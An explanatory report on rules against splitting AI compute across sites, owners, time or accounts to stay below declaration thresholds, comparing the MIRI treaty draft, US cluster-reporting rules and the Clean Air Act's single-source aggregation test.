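# Rules against splitting AI compute to stay below treaty declaration thresholds

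## What a compute declaration threshold is and how splitting defeats it

A compute declaration threshold is a quantity of AI computing hardware, or of computation used to train an AI model, above which the holder must report to an authority. "Compute" means processing power, which at this scale comes from specialised chips. Several proposals for international agreements on AI rely on such thresholds. A holder who wants to avoid reporting can split the same quantity into smaller pieces, each below the threshold, as also happens with reporting thresholds in banking and pollution law. This is called structuring. Drafters counter it with aggregation rules, which specify which pieces are counted together, and anti-structuring rules, which forbid splitting to avoid reporting.

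No treaty that sets compute declaration thresholds is in force. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the proposal to Chinese officials in September 2026. It did not cover chip export controls, and Beijing had not said whether it would accept. The available material is therefore mostly drafts. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, provide a detailed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of AI that outdoes humans at every cognitive task.

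Much of the technical work on splitting also comes from MIRI staff, so many of the figures below come from people who favour tight limits. But the counting problem does not depend on their aim. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that a government needs largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI development as to stop it. Even a treaty that only required reports of who has how many chips would have to define what counts as one holding.

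### Why agreements count chips

Ideally a treaty would limit what AI models can do, as Scher and colleagues would prefer, but nobody can predict a model's capabilities with confidence before it is trained, so they use computation as a proxy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists five reasons for choosing compute: advanced models require it; large installations are physical and therefore detectable; chips can't be copied the way data and algorithms can, so a government can withhold them; their capacity is measurable; and few companies have or make them. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

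Splitting compute across small sites makes it harder to detect, because a small room of servers draws little power and looks like any other. It also makes inspection harder, because inspectors can no longer work from a short list of addresses. It doesn't change the need for chips or how easy they are to measure. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres still held the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, in August 2026, but Barnett expects the chips to spread. Monitoring a high share of chips is also no guarantee, because the absolute number left unmonitored may still be enough for a large training run.

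Under Scher and colleagues' draft, declaring chips brings many further duties. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must give the treaty's technical body a register of every set of chips above the threshold, with their location, type, number, serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. The state must update the register at least every 90 days, and must give 14 days' notice and obtain approval before moving AI chips. Declared sites must accept continuous monitoring, which may involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or rerunning a declared job to check that the operator described it truthfully. If these measures don't give enough assurance, the operator must switch the chips off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

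A holder who stays below the threshold escapes nearly all of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US research organisation RAND, distinguishes checking declared compute from ensuring that nobody has undeclared compute, whether in hidden data centres or in large, scattered collections of chips. Cameras and power meters at declared sites help only with the first task. Once a holder has successfully split its compute, the remaining safeguard is the search for undeclared chips.

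Declaration rules use a threshold mainly because nobody could enforce a rule that covered every chip. Scher and colleagues judge that a data centre of 100,000 chips is easy to find and that one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They set their threshold at 16 of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-centre chip. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the threshold by accident. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares the set to the cluster of a well-funded university lab.

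The lower the threshold, the more sites someone needs to split their chips across to stay below it. Someone with 100,000 H100s needs ten sites to stay within a limit of 10,000 per site, and 6,250 sites to stay within a limit of 16. A low threshold is therefore a partial defence against splitting, but it creates much more work for inspectors. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) considered excluding data centres with few AI chips from the checks, but concluded that inspectors might have to monitor even relatively small ones, because several could join in one large training run.

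### Hardware thresholds and training thresholds

A threshold on hardware and a threshold on a training run measure different things, much as a kilowatt differs from a kilowatt-hour.

A hardware threshold is based on how fast a set of chips can calculate, whether or not they are switched on. Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. Because chip models differ, drafters convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

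US export controls use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which Scher and colleagues adopt alongside the H100-equivalent:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, not counting any speed-up from skipping zeros. The formula multiplies by 2 because each step contains two operations. For an H100 at 16 bits, the result is 989 × 16 = 15,824, and for sixteen H100s it is 253,184. The formula includes bit length because chips process shorter numbers faster. An H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so multiplying by bit length gives it about the same score at both.

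A training threshold is based on the total number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, regardless of how many chips are used or how long training takes. The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties at 10^25 FLOP and California's SB 53 at 10^26, as Rahman (2026) notes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Treaty drafts set lower thresholds; Miotti and Wasil's *An International Treaty to Implement a Global Compute Cap* (2023) proposes safeguards from 10^21 FLOP and a moratorium from 10^24. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring runs above 10^22 FLOP and banning those above 10^24.

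Time connects the two kinds of threshold. Take 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation, meaning that half of their theoretical speed goes into useful work:

- Speed: 16 × 1,978 trillion × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s.
- Time to reach 10^22 FLOP: about 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days.
- Time to reach 10^24 FLOP: a hundred times as long, or two years.

Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. With 16-bit numbers at the same utilisation, both times would double. The draft counts either the raw number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so using shorter numbers doesn't lower a developer's counted total.

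The calculation explains why the draft sets its hardware threshold where it does. An undeclared set of 16 chips can reach the monitored level in about a week, but a run to the banned level would take two years, which makes it "somewhat impractical". Sharing the work with more sets would shorten that time, but for a long time separate sites couldn't do this efficiently because training required very fast links between chips. Newer training methods need far less communication, and Rahman finds that sites that each stay below the draft's hardware threshold can now jointly exceed its limit on training.

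Some critics think this defeats the whole approach. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports the view of a sceptic, Mueller, that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would take total control of the world's distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic at best. This is a strong objection to any scheme that depends on watching every machine. A declaration rule needs less than that, because serious training still takes many expensive chips, and somebody sells them, houses them and pays for their electricity. But Mueller could still be proved right if training comes to need far less compute. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and accepts that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were ever enough to train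 a dangerous model.

### Four ways to split

A holder can split compute across places by keeping chips in several buildings, none of which contains enough to count. A holder can also split it across legal owners without moving the chips, by having several companies each own a part while one person or parent company directs them all. Splitting across time means buying chips in instalments, or training a model in stages that each stay under the limit. A customer who rents compute can split the work across several accounts or cloud companies, so that no one company's records show the total.

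*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) calls this compute structuring, after the financial practice, and focuses mainly on rented compute. Its list also includes disguising a training job as another kind of computing. That is a separate problem, because a rule for adding up training compute won't help if the job doesn't look like training.

The four methods have different drawbacks. Splitting compute across sites slows training because data has to travel over weaker links, and the appeal of this method depends on the state of the technology. Dividing ownership or opening more accounts costs little more than legal fees and administration, and would have worked just as well ten years ago. A determined holder can combine the methods and also place some of the compute abroad. The UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions developers who rent data-centre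 capacity in another jurisdiction to get around controls at home.

### Aggregation rules and anti-structuring rules

Suppose a treaty's declaration threshold is 16 H100-equivalents, and a company has three server rooms on one street with 12 each. An aggregation rule that groups all of a company's sites within a kilometre gives a total of 36, so the company must declare them, even if it used three rooms only because no landlord on the street had a bigger one. The company would break an anti-structuring rule only if it chose three rooms in order to stay under 16.

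An aggregation rule is easier to apply than an anti-structuring rule. The company can work out in advance whether it must declare, and an inspector can check with a map and a chip count. But the rule has a distance limit, so a fourth room 1,100 metres away falls outside it. Extending the limit brings in more holders who never meant to avoid declaring. An anti-structuring rule has no such limit, but somebody has to prove that the holder split its compute to avoid declaring it, using internal messages or an arrangement that makes no sense otherwise. This will often be hard with data centres, because there are ordinary reasons to spread machines around, such as electricity supply or being near customers.

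An anti-structuring rule takes the legal form of an anti-avoidance clause. Some of these clauses only disregard the split and count the pieces as one holding. Others punish it, as US law does when a customer splits cash transactions to avoid a bank's report. Drafters can both add up the pieces and forbid splitting, and Scher and colleagues do some of each.

### Two layers of obligation

A treaty binds states, so the company with the three rooms has no obligations under it until a national law imposes them. In Scher and colleagues' draft, each state promises not to carry out banned training or permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so, and must ensure that large sets of chips on its territory end up in declared facilities. As an example of how national law can bind companies, they cite the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the United States ratified it, Congress passed an implementing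 act in 1998, and that act, together with Commerce Department regulations, put the duties on American firms.

If national laws group compute holdings differently, neither country might count all the compute of a firm active in both. One remedy is to align the laws. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, harmonise and monitor domestic regimes based on compute.

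The party splitting its chips also differs between the two layers. A firm that splits its chips is hiding them from its own government, which can demand sales records, question technicians and search the premises. Other governments have a harder time detecting splitting by a state, because that state controls the records, the police and the company register. An elaborate ownership test may therefore catch a firm, but it does very little against a state that can invent the owners.

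### The drafter's choices, in order

Whoever writes the rule has six decisions to make, and the later ones build on the earlier.

1. The unit comes first, because nothing can be added up without one. Speed alone may be too little: Rahman recommends that clusters register by memory as well, since memory limits the size of the model that a set of chips can train. A more radical choice appears in Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, who would have each AI company account for all the chip-hours it uses, converted to a common measure such as H100-equivalents, in a disclosure that might appear every two weeks. Dividing chips among buildings then achieves nothing. Work that runs on somebody else's chips becomes the weak point, and Dean and Larsen list it among the loopholes that worry them most.

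2. Next the drafter decides which sites form one site. The test can be distance, a shared fence, a network connection, or joint work on the same job.

3. The grouping of owners follows. It can stop at the company named on the deed, climb to the ultimate parent at the top of the ownership chain, or follow real control wherever it lies.

4. A time window settles how far back purchases, transfers and training runs count towards the total. If it is short, patience defeats it, while a long one obliges everybody to keep records for years.

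5. Only now does the avoidance clause make sense, because its job is to deal with arrangements that slip past the groupings already chosen. The drafter has to say whose purpose matters, what proves it, and whether the penalty is a fine or merely a recount.

6. Last come the means of checking. Reports by the holders themselves are the cheapest, with inspections to confirm them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which cloud companies confirm that a developer has notified the authorities before they grant access to large amounts of compute. Scher and Thiergart would follow the chips from the factory onwards instead of hunting for secret buildings, partly because many data centres can act as one.

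In practice, this last decision limits the others. A test based on distance needs little more than addresses and a chip count, while a test based on network links needs access to the equipment. A test based on control needs corporate records that some countries do not keep and others will not share.

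## What current and proposed compute rules count

Most compute rules that governments and researchers have written so far measure one cluster at a time, regardless of what else its owner has. They differ mainly in how they define a single cluster.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the US Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster. A report had to give the cluster's location and total computing power. Commerce could write its own definition of a cluster, but until it did so, a cluster was a set of machines that met three conditions at once:

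- They stood in a single data centre.
- Data-centre networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connected them "transitively", meaning either directly or through other machines in the set.
- Together they could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

Machines that failed any of these tests didn't have to be reported. The order didn't define a data centre, so two buildings on one campus, each capable of 6 × 10^19 operations per second, might have counted as one reportable cluster or two exempt ones. Two such buildings in different cities were exempt however fast the connection between them. The networking condition covered two machines with no direct cable between them if both had fast links to a third. It didn't cover machines with slower connections, even if they were in the same room and had the same owner.

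The capacity condition corresponds to about 101,000 H100s computing with 16-bit numbers, or about half as many with 8-bit numbers. The order didn't specify which length to use, so an operator with 70,000 H100s could have been above or below the threshold depending on which speed it quoted.

None of the conditions covered the owner's other clusters. On the 16-bit count, a company with 900,000 H100s split evenly across ten data centres would not have had to report any of them.

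The order also told Commerce to propose a rule requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Until Commerce defined those models, a model counted if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the same three conditions. A foreign customer who split the training between two data centres could therefore fall outside this interim test, even if one cloud company ran both and could see the total. The order's separate duty on AI developers did not have this gap, because it applied above 10^26 operations wherever the training took place.

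### Commerce's 2024 proposal

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed defining a cluster as a set of machines transitively connected at more than 300 Gbit/s, with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second (Federal Register, 2024). The proposal dropped the words "single datacenter", so two neighbouring buildings with fast enough fibre between them could count as one cluster. But it still required "data center networking" and didn't specify whether a cable between two data centres qualified.

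Tripling the required link speed had the opposite effect, because machines connected at 200 Gbit/s met the old test but would fail the new one. (Rahman gives 300 Gbit/s for both documents, but the order set 100.) A definition that requires very fast links also covers fewer of the machines that can do large-scale training as low-bandwidth training methods improve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites research in which large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines.

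BIS specified that one multiply-and-add step would count as two operations and that speed-ups from skipping zeros wouldn't count. It left open how to account for the bit length of the numbers.

The proposed reporting duty would have fallen on each "covered U.S. person", a term that included citizens, permanent residents, anyone located in the country, and organisations formed under US law, together with their foreign branches. The proposal did not add a subsidiary's machines to its parent's. A US company's Irish branch would therefore have had to report a large cluster, but a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland would not, because it was not a covered person. The subsidiary's cluster would have gone unreported unless BIS treated the American parent as possessing it.

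Companies would report quarterly on their plans for the next six months. A company that had reported once and then had no reportable activity would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. That is a modest safeguard against splitting, since a company that broke up its cluster would stay in contact with BIS for nearly two years. But the company wouldn't have to say where the chips had gone.

With a threshold this high, BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the limits for models and clusters. An agency can question 15 well-known companies directly, so gaps in the definition matter less than they would in a rule covering thousands of holders. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which removed the mandate BIS had based its proposal on.

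### The MIRI draft's "covered chip cluster"

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues sets its limit about 6,300 times lower than the US order did. A "covered chip cluster" is "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or memory. Chips form a networked cluster if any one of three links joins them:

- They are physically co-located.
- The bandwidth between separate machines adds up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
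- Their operator has networked them to perform workloads together.

Under the draft, one link, such as a shared building, is enough to form a covered cluster, whereas the US order required every condition to hold. In the draft's example, three servers with eight H100s each count because they are in the same building, even if no cable connects them.

| | 2023 US order | 2024 US proposal | MIRI draft as amended |
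|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second | More than about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s |
| Memory | No test | No test | More than 1,280 GB, as an alternative to capacity |
| Location | Single data centre, required | No test | Co-location, sufficient as a link |
| Connection | Over 100 Gbit/s, required | Over 300 Gbit/s, required | Over 25 Gbit/s in total, sufficient as a link |
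| Joint work | No test | No test | Sufficient as a link |
| Common owner | No test | No test | No test |

Co-location is the easiest link between chips to check, but the draft doesn't say how close the chips must be. Its example covers a single building but not two buildings that share a car park. Co-location also groups chips owned by unrelated companies. If ten companies rent space in one building and each installs two H100s, the building contains 20 and exceeds the limit, although each tenant is well below it. National law would have to specify who makes the declaration, presumably the landlord.

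According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. But the draft applies this limit to the combined bandwidth between machines, not to each connection. Read literally, a little over 250 sites with ordinary 0.1 Gbit/s connections would together exceed it. Inspectors might welcome this, but it fits poorly with the drafters' comparison to ordinary internet connections. The draft needs to specify whether the total covers one site or a whole network, and whether it means line capacity or actual traffic.

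The joint-workload link has no minimum speed or maximum distance, so it covers a training run spread across any number of small sites. The draft therefore prohibited unmonitored split training from the start. According to MIRI, the difficulty is proving a violation, because the operator of a small site that is discovered can deny that it works with any other site.

Timing is also a problem. Two server rooms in different cities become a cluster when they start a shared job, and perhaps stop being one when it ends, but states need only update their registers every 90 days. A rule covering all chips capable of joint work would avoid this, but it would include almost every AI chip with an internet connection.

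### Does "any set" have a boundary?

Taken alone, the phrase "any set of AI chips" doesn't limit which chips can be grouped together. One chip in Lima and twenty in Oslo would be a set. On this reading, every AI chip in the world belongs to some set above 16 H100-equivalents, so states would have to place all of them in declared facilities.

The rest of the draft counts against that reading. Article V expressly allows small stockpiles to stay outside declared facilities, which would have no effect if every chip already belonged to a covered cluster. The drafters' notes describe clusters as "sets of interconnected chips above a small size". They also discuss the risk of someone building a cluster out of "loose" chips, which makes sense only if loose chips don't already form one. So the three links probably set the boundary for both halves of the phrase.

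A reading that is only probably correct is a weak basis for a treaty, because states will argue over every word. A state accusing a rival could use the broad reading, and the rival would answer with the narrow one. Adding a sentence that says chips form a set only if one of the links joins them would settle the dispute in favor of the narrow reading.

Under the narrow reading, it doesn't matter who owns the chips. A company could keep 15 H100s in each of ten cities, 150 in all, and have no covered cluster as long as the sites didn't work together and the bandwidth between them stayed low. Inspectors therefore don't need to find out who owns the chips in a building, and a company can't avoid the rule by dividing one server room among ten shell companies. But one owner can build up a large reserve of undeclared chips and link them later. An inspector who finds one of the ten rooms has no reason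 under the definition to ask about the other nine.

### What Article V adds

Article V contains the duty to declare, and its first three paragraphs deal with some of the splitting that the definition misses.

Paragraph 1 requires each state to keep its covered clusters in declared facilities that inspectors can reach. The draft suggests, for example, a journey of no more than 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state also must not house AI chips in so many locations that monitoring them all becomes infeasible, and it must consolidate them further if the treaty's technical body asks. The rule doesn't require proof of motive, so a state that scattered its chips for ordinary commercial reasons would still have to bring them together.

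The paragraph gives no maximum number of sites, and what is feasible depends on how many inspectors the technical body can pay. Each member of the draft's Executive Council, at first the United States and China, can also veto the technical body's decisions, so either country could block a request to consolidate its own sites.

Paragraph 2 lets smaller stockpiles remain undeclared on three conditions. Holders must not combine or network them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. The rotation condition addresses evasion that a one-day count can't detect, since each site may be under the limit on the day of the inspection. The paragraph describes exempt chips as totaling below 16 H100-equivalents, but the definition covers sets above 16, so two standard eight-chip H100 servers, at exactly 16, fit neither description.

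States must also make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and detect new clusters, and the drafters' notes apply this to sales of more than one H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues considered requiring registration of every such chip and sale. They decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued the large clusters, and they expect whistleblowers to help find new ones. If a company kept 15 chips in each of ten cities, sales records might reveal all 150, but nothing in the draft would require the company to declare them merely because it had bought them all.

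Paragraph 3 contains the anti-structuring rule. While states are locating and consolidating their clusters, they must not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to evade the requirement or to cause a set that would have been a covered cluster to stop being one. The second part seems meant to catch cases in which nobody can prove an intention to evade, but its wording is unclear. Suppose a university with 24 H100s sells 12 to another university because it needs the money. The sale turns a covered cluster into two exempt sets, although neither university wanted to avoid inspection. The sale breaks the rule if "to cause" refers to the result, but not if it refers to the seller's aim. The technical body would at least learn of the sale, because transfers require advance notice.

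The paragraph doesn't seem to cover two other cases. A company that bought its chips for ten separate cities has never disaggregated anything, and a company that followed the negotiations could break up its cluster before the agreement took effect. Covering the first case requires a rule that counts an owner's sites together. A reference date earlier than the signing would cover the second.

The drafters also discuss phasing in declarations. Data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents would be declared within 10 days, and those above 10,000 within the next 30. The drafters acknowledge that this would give states more opportunity to hide chips. It would also give the owner of a large site a few weeks to divide it into parts below the next threshold.

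If splitting became common, the technical body could lower the limit. The drafters mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible new limit. The body's director-general can make an urgent change immediately, but it lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

### The memory limit

The first version of the definition measured only computing speed. As Rahman points out, chips of similar speed can carry very different amounts of memory. A site just under the speed limit could have 4,000 GB, more than three times the 1,280 GB of sixteen H100s, and so train a larger model. In April 2026 MIRI announced an amendment under which a set of chips also counts if it has more than 1,280 GB of memory.

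Whether a group of chips reaches the memory limit or the speed limit first depends on the type of chip. By Rahman's figures, each chip in NVIDIA's newer GB200 NVL72 rack has 192 GB of memory and is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100. Seven of them exceed the memory limit but stay just within the speed limit, and eight exceed both. The rule therefore allows about six of these chips, compared with sixteen H100s.

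The text doesn't apply the change consistently. Article II still defines an H100-equivalent purely by computing speed, and Article V still describes a covered cluster only by its "capacity". The formal definition would probably prevail, but an operator with slow, memory-rich chips could argue otherwise.

To judge how much the limit matters, Rahman built a simulator that estimates what a developer would pay for hardware to exceed various training thresholds while keeping every site within the original speed limit:

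- Passing 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the MIRI draft bans training, would cost less than $2 million and take only a handful of sites.
- Passing the EU's 10^25 FLOP would cost about $31 million, with a few dozen sites.
- Passing California's 10^26 FLOP would cost about $3.8 billion, with several thousand sites.

Splitting the 10^25 run over a typical home internet connection would cost about three times as much as training in one place. Rahman thinks developers have little reason to pay this now but might if regulation became a serious obstacle.

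The memory limit raises these costs, but the two accounts differ on how much. According to Rahman's paper, it forces a developer to operate about five times as many sites for a model of equal quality and adds roughly 50 percent to the cost of a 10^25 run. MIRI's earlier blog post gives the same fivefold increase in sites but a near doubling of cost for a "frontier-scale" model. Neither account explains the difference, and the post doesn't specify the model's size. Applied to the $31 million estimate, the two increases give totals of about $46 million and just under $62 million, either of which a large AI company could afford.

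The additional sites are probably the greater obstacle, because each needs equipment, electricity and technicians, any of whom might report it. Even so, Rahman rates the memory limit as only moderately effective on its own. The amendment also doesn't make the cheapest violation, breaking the draft's main ban, any more expensive, because the estimate of less than $2 million for 10^24 FLOP already assumes sites with no more than 1,280 GB each.

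All these numbers are extrapolations from a simulation. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and at most 16 copies training in parallel. The estimates extend those results to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run of this kind that Rahman found used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the draft's banned level, and its results matched or beat the simulator's predictions. But the estimates assume that the developer has unlimited good training data and can keep the operation going for up to two years without being discovered. The finding that split training can pass 10^24 FLOP looks fairly secure, since that is only about twice the compute developers have already used this way. The figures for 10^26 FLOP are much less certain.

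### Other thresholds, and the rules of late 2026

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and found a hardware threshold in only three: the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). *A Narrow Path* would require a licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s at 16 bits, and ban clusters above 10^19. The thresholds in *Keep the Future Human* are ten times higher, with a licence above 10^18 and a ban above 10^20. The 2023 US order required only a report at 10^20, the level where *Keep the Future Human* would ban the cluster.

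These choices determine how many sites splitting would require. Splitting 100,000 H100s would take 6,250 sites under the MIRI limit, about 1,000 under the licensing limit of Miotti and colleagues, and about 100 under Aguirre's. All three limits are well below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten estimate, from one open-source analysis, that satellites begin to find data centres reliably. The proposals would therefore rely on honest declarations, sales records and informants for most of the sites they cover.

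In the second half of 2026 the United States returned to regulating access to computing power, this time through export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent customers from circumventing existing chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

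The November rule applies a test missing from all three cluster definitions: it covers customers based on who owns them, including through a chain of parent companies. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule simply by renting chips through a subsidiary in Singapore. But the rule doesn't add together everything that one owner holds, and it doesn't bring back a general duty to declare clusters.

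A bill in the US House of Representatives sets its threshold by electrical power. It would require AI data centres above 50 megawatts to report their environmental footprint to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, 50 megawatts would supply about 50,000 H100s. Power is easier to check than chip counts because the utility already meters it. But measuring power doesn't determine what counts as one data centre. A developer with two 40-megawatt halls on adjoining plots would have to report only if the law treated them as a single site.

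## Grouping nearby sites: the US Clean Air Act's single-source test

US air-pollution law has long had to settle whether neighbouring facilities count as one site or two. The Clean Air Act imposes its heaviest duties only on a "major source", a plant that could emit more than a set tonnage of some pollutant in a year. A company that can present one large plant as two smaller ones may escape those duties. Companies, regulators and courts have therefore disagreed since the 1970s about what counts as a single source.

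The tonnage threshold depends on the industry and local air quality. Where the air meets federal standards, the threshold is 100 tons a year for listed industries such as oil refineries and 250 for all others, according to the eCFR's *Prevention of significant deterioration of air quality*, the government's online text of the rule. The threshold is lower where the air is bad. In San Antonio, which has a "serious" ozone problem, it is 50 tons for nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone.

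Anyone building a major source needs a permit before construction starts. In areas that meet federal air quality standards, the builder must install the best available pollution controls, with some allowance for cost. In areas that don't, such as San Antonio, the builder must match the lowest achievable emission rate regardless of cost and offset the new emissions with cuts elsewhere in the region. The public can comment before the permit is issued.

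A minor source faces much lighter permitting rules, especially in Texas. *The Great Power Secession* (Hester, 2026) describes tiers of Texas permits. In the least demanding tier, a data centre can qualify for dozens of emergency diesel engines, totalling more than 150 megawatts, with no individual public notice and no chance of a hearing. In the next tier, a small gas-fired power plant can register within weeks. S&P Global reported in August 2026 that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has proposed dropping the federal requirement that states give notice before issuing minor permits, which would make minor status even more attractive.

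Floodlight's *Planned Texas data centers could emit more greenhouse gases than many countries* (2026) identified at least 38 Texas data centres with minor permits issued since 2024. More than half estimated their nitrogen oxide emissions at just under a threshold, including one in Whitney at 249.1 tons against a limit of 250. This doesn't prove splitting, since a company may lawfully design a plant to fit under a limit. But reporters could see the pattern only because Texas requires these smaller sources to register too. If a compute treaty required nothing of holders below its threshold, there would be no record of similar clustering.

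### The three conditions

The federal rule defines a source as any "building, structure, facility, or installation" that emits a regulated pollutant. It then groups polluting activities into one source if they meet three conditions:

- They belong to the same industrial grouping, meaning that their codes in the government's Standard Industrial Classification start with the same two digits.
- They are on contiguous or adjacent properties.
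- The same person controls them, or persons under common control do.

All three conditions must hold. If one fails, the activities are separate sources and the regulator can't add their emissions together.

The list grew out of a lawsuit over the EPA's 1978 definition of a source, which covered any combination of equipment on neighbouring land under one owner. Industry groups challenged the definition, and in *Alabama Power v. Costle* (1979) the federal appeals court in Washington partly agreed with them. It held that the EPA could treat a whole plant as one source, but could not group units merely because they were neighbours with a common owner. The group also had to fit the ordinary meaning of the statute's words.

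In 1980 the EPA responded by adding the industrial code to the test. It had considered asking whether activities work together, but feared that this would require endless analysis of individual plants. It allowed for function only in the case of a "support facility", which takes the code of the operation it mainly serves, so a boiler house takes the code of the paper mill it supplies.

The EPA didn't specify how close sites must be to count as "adjacent". It said it wouldn't treat a coal mine and a power station 20 miles apart as one source, even if one company owned both of them and the railway linking them. It would decide nearer cases one at a time. The EPA's *Single Source Determination* index lists letters on such questions dated from 1980 to 2020.

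### How near is adjacent?

Summit Petroleum ran a plant in Rosebush, Michigan, that removed hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. About 100 wells fed the plant through underground pipes. The wells were between 500 feet and eight miles from the plant, spread over some 43 square miles, and Summit owned the wells and the pipes but not the land in between. The plant alone could emit just under 100 tons a year, the threshold for a federal operating permit, and counting any one well's emissions with the plant's would put the total over that threshold.

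Summit asked the EPA in January 2005 whether its wells and plant counted as one source or many, and received the final answer in October 2010. The Sixth Circuit's *Summit Petroleum Corporation v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2012) describes how the agency's approach changed during that time. In 2007 William Wehrum, then the acting head of the EPA's air office, advised that closeness mattered most in oil and gas, and gave the width of a highway or a city block as examples. The agency withdrew that advice in September 2009 and later grouped Summit's wells with the plant because they were "truly interrelated".

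The court rejected this reasoning by two votes to one. The majority held that "adjacent" means physically near, so distant sites are not adjacent however closely their operations are linked. The court sent the case back for the EPA to decide whether the wells were near enough, but did not set a distance.

In a December 2012 memo, the EPA told its regional offices that it would follow the ruling only in the four states of the Sixth Circuit (Bumpers and Williams 2013, *Sixth Circuit Pushes Back on Oil and Gas Aggregation under CAA*). Another appeals court struck the memo down in 2014. Until then, the same layout of plant and wells could count as several sources in Ohio and one in Oklahoma. If each member of a treaty interpreted "site" for itself, this inconsistency would be permanent, because no higher court could correct it.

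The EPA finally set a distance for oil and gas sites in the Federal Register's *Source Determination for Certain Emission Units in the Oil and Natural Gas* (2016). Two well sites are now adjacent if they are within a quarter of a mile, measured from the centre of the equipment, and share equipment such as storage tanks. Most of Summit's wells would fail that test. But the nearest, at 500 feet, could still count if it shared equipment with the plant, and adding a single well was enough to bring the total above 100 tons.

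The rule doesn't specify whether a chain of adjacent sites counts as one source. Suppose site B shares a tank with site A, 400 yards to one side, and with site C, 400 yards to the other. B is adjacent to both, but A and C are 800 yards apart. The 2023 US order on computing clusters avoided this ambiguity by using the word "transitively".

For all other industries, the EPA's *"Adjacent" Guidance* of 2019 made physical nearness the test for adjacency nationwide but set no fixed distance. *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource Hub for Data Center Developers*, a note by the law firm Jackson Walker, confirms that the guidance is still in effect, and the EPA's *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, last updated in October 2026, includes it. Data-centre developers therefore know that a shared purpose won't make two distant sites count as one, but they don't know exactly how far apart the sites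 must be.

### Who controls what?

The third condition, common control, is easy to apply when one company owns everything, but harder when one company builds on another's land or exists mainly to serve its neighbour. For decades the EPA treated such dependence as evidence of common control.

The EPA abandoned that approach in April 2018, in a letter to Pennsylvania's environment department. Meadowbrook Energy planned to process gas from the Keystone landfill next door, and the state wanted to know whether the two were one source. Wehrum, by then back in charge of the air office, replied that control means the power to dictate another business's decisions that affect whether air rules apply to it or whether it complies with them. Buying a neighbour's gas doesn't confer that power. The EPA concluded that Meadowbrook and the landfill weren't under common control, though it left the formal decision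 to the state.

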